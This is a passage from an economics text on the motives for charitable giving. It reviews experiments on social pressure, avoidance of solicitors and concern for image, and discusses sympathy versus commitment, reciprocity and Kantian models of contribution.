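To find out how many givers would rather not have been asked, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, sent solicitors to 7,668 households around Chicago on behalf of either a well-known local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity from another state. Some households had no warning, while others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group's flyer also had a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed. People who enjoy giving should use the flyer to make sure they are at home, while people who give under pressure should use it to be out.

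Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The flyer cut this to about 37%, and the flyer with a box to about 32%. The plain flyer didn't change how many people gave, which fits a mixture of the two kinds of giver. With the box, the share of households that gave fell from 7% to about 5% for the hospital and from 5% to about 3% for the other charity. Nearly all the lost gifts were $10 or less. A busy person who wanted the hospital to have the money could have sent a cheque or given online, but only one household in the experiment did.

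DellaVigna and colleagues then estimated how unpleasant it is to refuse a solicitor. Saying no was as bad as losing about $3.80 when the charity was the hospital and $1.40 when it was the other charity. In their model this discomfort shrinks evenly as the gift rises to $10, so each dollar given to the hospital relieves 38 cents of it. That is too little to make someone give if they care nothing for the hospital. They estimated that 75% of people cared nothing for the charity that was asking, and these people refuse and feel bad. But the pressure can sway people who care a little. If someone values a dollar given to the hospital at 70 cents, the 38 cents of relief raises the value of giving it to $1.08, so they give $10. They get $7 worth of satisfaction from the gift, which leaves them 80 cents better off than if they had refused but $3 worse off than if nobody had knocked.

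An estimated half of the donors were in this position and would have preferred to avoid the visit. Some may have given to look generous, to themselves or to others, but 12% of the households offered the box ticked it, which is also a visible refusal. The result applies to small gifts made in person. DellaVigna and colleagues point out that the same households probably gave to other charities for other reasons, and according to a summary by Oxford University Press (2012), pressure should explain less of the response to appeals by mail.

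Social pressure can keep average gifts up in a population of any size, as long as fundraisers keep going door to door, because the discomfort of refusing doesn't depend on how much the charity has. Name-Correa and Yildirim added this pressure to the standard model of pure altruism by assuming that each donor feels worse the further their gift falls short of a norm, such as the amount the fundraiser suggests. People who would have given less than the norm raise their gifts, and generous people cut theirs because the others are now giving more. As the population grows, altruism stops affecting the decision and only the pressure matters. If being a dollar short of a $20 norm feels as bad as losing $1.10, a person gives $20 whether there are a hundred donors or a million. If it feels as bad as losing 90 cents, the same person gives nothing once the population is large.

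### Empathy and the spoken request

In December 2009, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman worked with the Salvation Army, a Christian charity whose volunteers ring bells beside collecting kettles before Christmas. The researchers placed bell ringers at one or both main doors of a supermarket near Boston. Sometimes the ringers only rang the bell, and at other times they also looked at shoppers and said, "Please give today."

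Those three words, with a greeting, raised the number of givers and the money collected by 45 to 69%. But when a ringer spoke at one door, nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used it went in or out another way. Hardly anybody avoided a silent ringer. Donations ranged from 30 cents a minute with one silent ringer to a dollar a minute with two who spoke, although the charity and the opportunity to give were the same throughout.

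Andreoni and colleagues attribute both effects to empathy. They argue that a direct request makes people feel for those in need, much as the smell of fresh bread makes people hungry. People can then give and feel good or refuse and feel guilty. Those who know this about themselves avoid being asked, while a completely selfish shopper would have no reason to. An earlier laboratory experiment by Andreoni and Rao supports the idea. Andreoni and Payne report that dictators gave 16% when nobody could communicate, 24% when recipients could send a request, and nearly 29% when both sides could write. When the experimenters had dictators first imagine themselves in the recipient's place, one-way messages worked as well as a two-way exchange.

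Pressure could also explain the supermarket results, because it is harder to walk past someone who has spoken to you. Andreoni and colleagues accept that the door-to-door model fits their results if a spoken request brings more pressure than a bell. But according to Andreoni and Payne, when both doors were covered, the shoppers who could no longer avoid the ringers gave about as often, and as much, as everyone else. This favours empathy, because if those shoppers had been avoiding the ringers to escape an awkward refusal, more of them should have refused.

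The size of the avoidance is uncertain because the experiment had only 16 blocks of time and the researchers had overlooked a third door, by the recycling area, that shoppers were using. In *Fair Weather Avoidance*, Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues (2014) repeated the test at a store in Anchorage, Alaska, where young men sold $1 badges for a little-known kidney charity. On days of normal weather, about a tenth of the people who would have used the solicitor's door chose the other one. On a 0°F day, when using the other door meant a cold walk, nobody seemed to. Avoidance appears to be real but much weaker in this setting than in the first experiment.

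### Being seen

Charities print lists of donors and name buildings after the largest ones, which suggests that part of the reward for giving comes from other people's opinion. Andreoni and Payne describe a dictator game that Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim used to test this in 2009. A dictator divided $20 with a recipient, but with some probability, known to both players, a random device set the gift to zero instead. A recipient who got nothing couldn't tell whether the dictator or the device was responsible.

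Altruists and people who enjoy giving itself should both ignore the device, since their decision matters only when the device doesn't override it. But as the device became more likely to step in, fewer dictators divided the money equally and more gave nothing. In another version, the device forced a gift of $1. Nobody had chosen to give exactly $1 in the first version, but now more and more dictators did so as the device became more active, using it to hide their choice.

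Payment can make a good deed less appealing for the same reason. Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying for blood would discourage some donors because they could no longer show that they were acting unselfishly. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson later offered some potential blood donors money. The offer made little difference to men but seemed to make women less willing to donate, and their willingness recovered when they could pass the money on to a charity.

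Concern for image can also motivate giving in a large population, because an audience's opinion depends on the gift and not on the charity's total. It explains public gifts much better than private ones, unless people also care how they see themselves. The dictator-game players who preferred not to know what the recipient would get, and then took the larger sum, behaved as though they cared about their self-image.

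### Sympathy and commitment

Sen's essay, which begins with Edgeworth's "first principle" of self-interest, separates two reasons for helping that bear on whether a giver who enjoys giving is an altruist. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you ill, and you act for that reason, you act from sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you act from commitment. Sen argued that sympathy is egoistic in one sense, because relieving the other person's pain relieves your own. Commitment means choosing something you expect to leave you worse off than another available option.

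Sen illustrated the difference with two boys who have a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he has. The reply is fair if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would have enjoyed the other's pleasure, but not if he would have taken it because he thought it right.

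Edgeworth's coefficient doesn't distinguish between these boys. It describes choices, not feelings, so it covers both commitment and what Sen called sympathy. The warm glow is ambiguous in a different way. Suppose two people each give $10 to a shelter and value the good their gift does at $2. One gets $16 worth of pleasure from giving. The other feels little and gives because they think they should, which leaves them $8 worse off. To fit both gifts, U(*c*, *G*, *g*) has to assign a value of at least $8 to *g* for each person, and an economist will say that both have a warm glow. The phrase is accurate for the first person but misleading for the second, who gives despite ending up worse off.

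Even the first person isn't obviously selfish. Joseph Butler, an English bishop, pointed out in the 1720s that people get pleasure from helping others only if they already want others to do well, so the pleasure may be a by-product of caring rather than the purpose of the gift. This fits evidence reported by Andreoni and Payne that people get more satisfaction from gifts to recipients in greater need. Some people, though, will pay for the pleasure even when the gift does no good. In Crumpler and Grossman's experiment, 57% of subjects gave to a charity whose income their gifts couldn't change. Most of the Pittsburgh students, by contrast, put nearly all their weight on the child's books. The word "altruist" therefore suits many people who enjoy giving, though probably not all of them.

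### Does the glow count?

Diamond found that the best tax policy depends on whether a government counts donors' pleasure as a benefit. The argument for counting it is that economists usually count whatever people value, without asking whether people should value it. Andreoni and Payne present the argument against by comparing charity to a market for sweaters. A shopper may be delighted to find a sweater at a bargain price, or annoyed to see it reduced the day after paying in full, but economists judge the market by who gets which sweaters and what they pay, not by these feelings. On this view, they should judge a system of charity by the meals it provides and what those meals cost.

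The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the delight over the sweater is small and brief, while in Andreoni's model the glow is the main reason people give. A better approach is to ask what the glow consists of in each case. Pleasure seems to be a benefit like any other, and a person who gives out of commitment gets no benefit to count. Relief from pressure is harder to deal with. The household that gave $10 to escape a $3.80 embarrassment was better off giving than refusing, but the same visit caused the embarrassment, so an economist who counts the relief must also count the pressure.

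When DellaVigna and colleagues did this, they found that a visit on behalf of the hospital lowered the average household's welfare by $1.10 and raised 24 cents after costs. The hospital would have to do about $4.60 of good with each dollar it gained for the campaign to be worthwhile. The other charity's campaign raised nothing after costs. Andreoni and colleagues estimated that the cost to shoppers of refusing and avoiding the bell ringers was almost as large as the donations. But they don't conclude that fundraising is harmful, because the money may be worth far more to the recipients than to the shoppers. And if people avoid requests as a form of self-control, that doesn't show they regret giving, just as people who avoid the bakery can still enjoy the bread.

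### Doing one's share

Other economists explain giving without any reward for the act. In *Reciprocity* (1984), the British economist Robert Sugden proposed that people follow a rule of fairness. If everyone else in a group you belong to contributes at least a certain amount, and you would like every member, yourself included, to contribute at least that much, then you must do so too. Otherwise you may do as you please, so you needn't contribute when others don't. You follow the rule because free riding on the others would be wrong.

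In the token game with four people and an *m* of 0.3, you must contribute if the other three do, since you would rather have 1.2 each than 1. If only two of them do, three tokens would return just 0.9 to each person. You would then prefer that none of the three of you contributed, so one free rider releases everyone from the obligation. In a group of a hundred with the same *m*, any four contributors have this obligation to one another, however many of the other 96 keep their tokens. Cooperation should therefore withstand more free riding in the larger group. But if each token instead returns a fixed total of 1.2, split equally among the group, contributors are obliged only if they make up more than five sixths of it. In a population of a million, one free rider in six is then enough to release everyone else.

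The rule also allows an outcome in which nobody gives, because people who see no contributions are not obliged to contribute. It explains why people keep giving better than it explains why they start.

The best support for conditional cooperation comes from the laboratory. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 students in groups of four how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half gave more as the others gave more, and about 30% gave nothing whatever the others gave. Most of those who gave more as others did still gave somewhat less than the others' average, which would make contributions decline from round to round, as they usually do. Neither altruism nor the usual warm glow implies that people give more when others give more.

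Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion but has other explanations. Callers to a public radio station pledged more after hearing about a large recent donation, according to Andreoni and Payne. On a film website, people who learned that they had rated fewer films than the typical user increased their monthly ratings by 530%, but Name-Correa and Yildirim note that those who had rated more than the typical user cut theirs by 62%. A duty to do one's share explains the increase better than the decrease, which looks more like a wish to be normal.

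Reciprocity could also help explain the fall in the share of American households that give, which the other models did not easily account for. If people give because others do, households that stop giving could lead others to stop, though nobody has shown that this happened.

### What if everyone did the same?

Jean-Jacques Laffont, a French economist, suggested in 1975 that some people choose as if everybody else in their position would make the same choice. His example was litter, where a single discarded can does little harm but everyone's cans would spoil the beach. Economists call this reasoning Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

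John Roemer turned the idea into an equilibrium for contributions, which he defends in *How We Cooperate* (2019). Each person asks whether they would like everyone's gifts, including their own, to rise or fall by the same percentage, and in equilibrium nobody wants such a change. The value each donor then puts on another dollar for the charity equals their share of total gifts, so someone who gives 1% of the total values it at one cent. Because the shares add up to 1, the last dollar is worth a dollar to the donors as a group, which makes the total efficient. With the pure altruist's logarithmic preferences, each person gives *aw*. If *a* is 0.02 and wealth is $50,000, each gives $1,000 in a population of any size, the same as a lone donor would give or a hundred donors would choose in a binding agreement.

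Few people give like that, so Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a mixture in *Homo Moralis* (2013). A person puts a weight of 1 − κ on what will actually happen and κ on what would happen if the others did likewise. They also showed that evolution can favour such people if they tend to meet others like themselves. In the token game, the gain from contributing becomes

(1 − κ)(*m* − 1) + κ(*mn* − 1),

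which is positive when κ is above (1 − *m*) / ((*n* − 1)*m*). This is exactly the threshold for Edgeworth's λ, so all the experiments that fit sympathy across different group sizes fit this kind of morality equally well.

The two motives separate when each extra dollar does less good. Suppose that everybody values the good at β ln *G*. A person who is partly Kantian gives until

1 = (1 − κ)β/*G* + κβ/*g*.

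The last term is identical to a logarithmic warm glow, although the person may feel no pleasure in giving. As the population grows, the term in *G* vanishes and the gift approaches κβ, no matter how much other donors give. Economists who observe only how donors respond to one another's gifts cannot distinguish this person from someone who loves giving.

A government grant would affect warm-glow givers differently from people who ask what would happen if everyone gave as they do. If the grant comes to $10 per person, people who ask that question see that everyone could give $10 less and leave the charity just as well off, so they cut their gifts by $10. Crowd-out is then complete in a population of any size, whereas warm-glow givers would barely respond. Ribar and Wilhelm estimated crowd-out of 13 cents on the dollar for relief charities, which favours warm glow unless donors don't know about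 the grants or follow a simpler rule, such as giving away a fixed share of their income.

The clearest evidence that people reason this way comes from their moral judgements, not their giving. In *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment*, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020) described a fisherman who wants to use a new kind of hook that would empty the lake if many people used it. Participants thought it less acceptable for him to use the hook when many others also wanted to, even though he would be the only one to use it and the lake would not be harmed.

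### Altruists with different causes

Without adding a motive, Chung explains the facts that led Andreoni to propose warm glow by supposing that altruists favour different causes. The model also offers an explanation for weak crowd-out. If good causes make one another more worthwhile, as clean streets may make people keener to look after a park, a grant for the streets raises private gifts to the park. Studies that combine such cases with ordinary crowd-out will find a small average effect. Chung bases the assumption largely on introspection and leaves others to test it.

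A further implication, which is easier to check, is that a society whose members favour different but compatible causes should give more than one in which everybody has the same favourite. A polarised society, where one group sees another's cause as evil, should give less than the diverse one. Data from Canadian neighbourhoods seem to contradict the first prediction. Andreoni and Payne report that a ten-percentage-point increase in ethnic diversity was associated with about $27 less giving per adult, a fall of around 14%. The number of givers did not change, but each gave less. However, ethnic diversity isn't the same as diversity of favourite causes, and measuring the causes directly would be a fairer test.

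Chung's altruists would also have kept all their money in Crumpler and Grossman's experiment. Subjects there could pick a favourite cause, as Chung's model requires, and most gave to it even though their gifts did no good.
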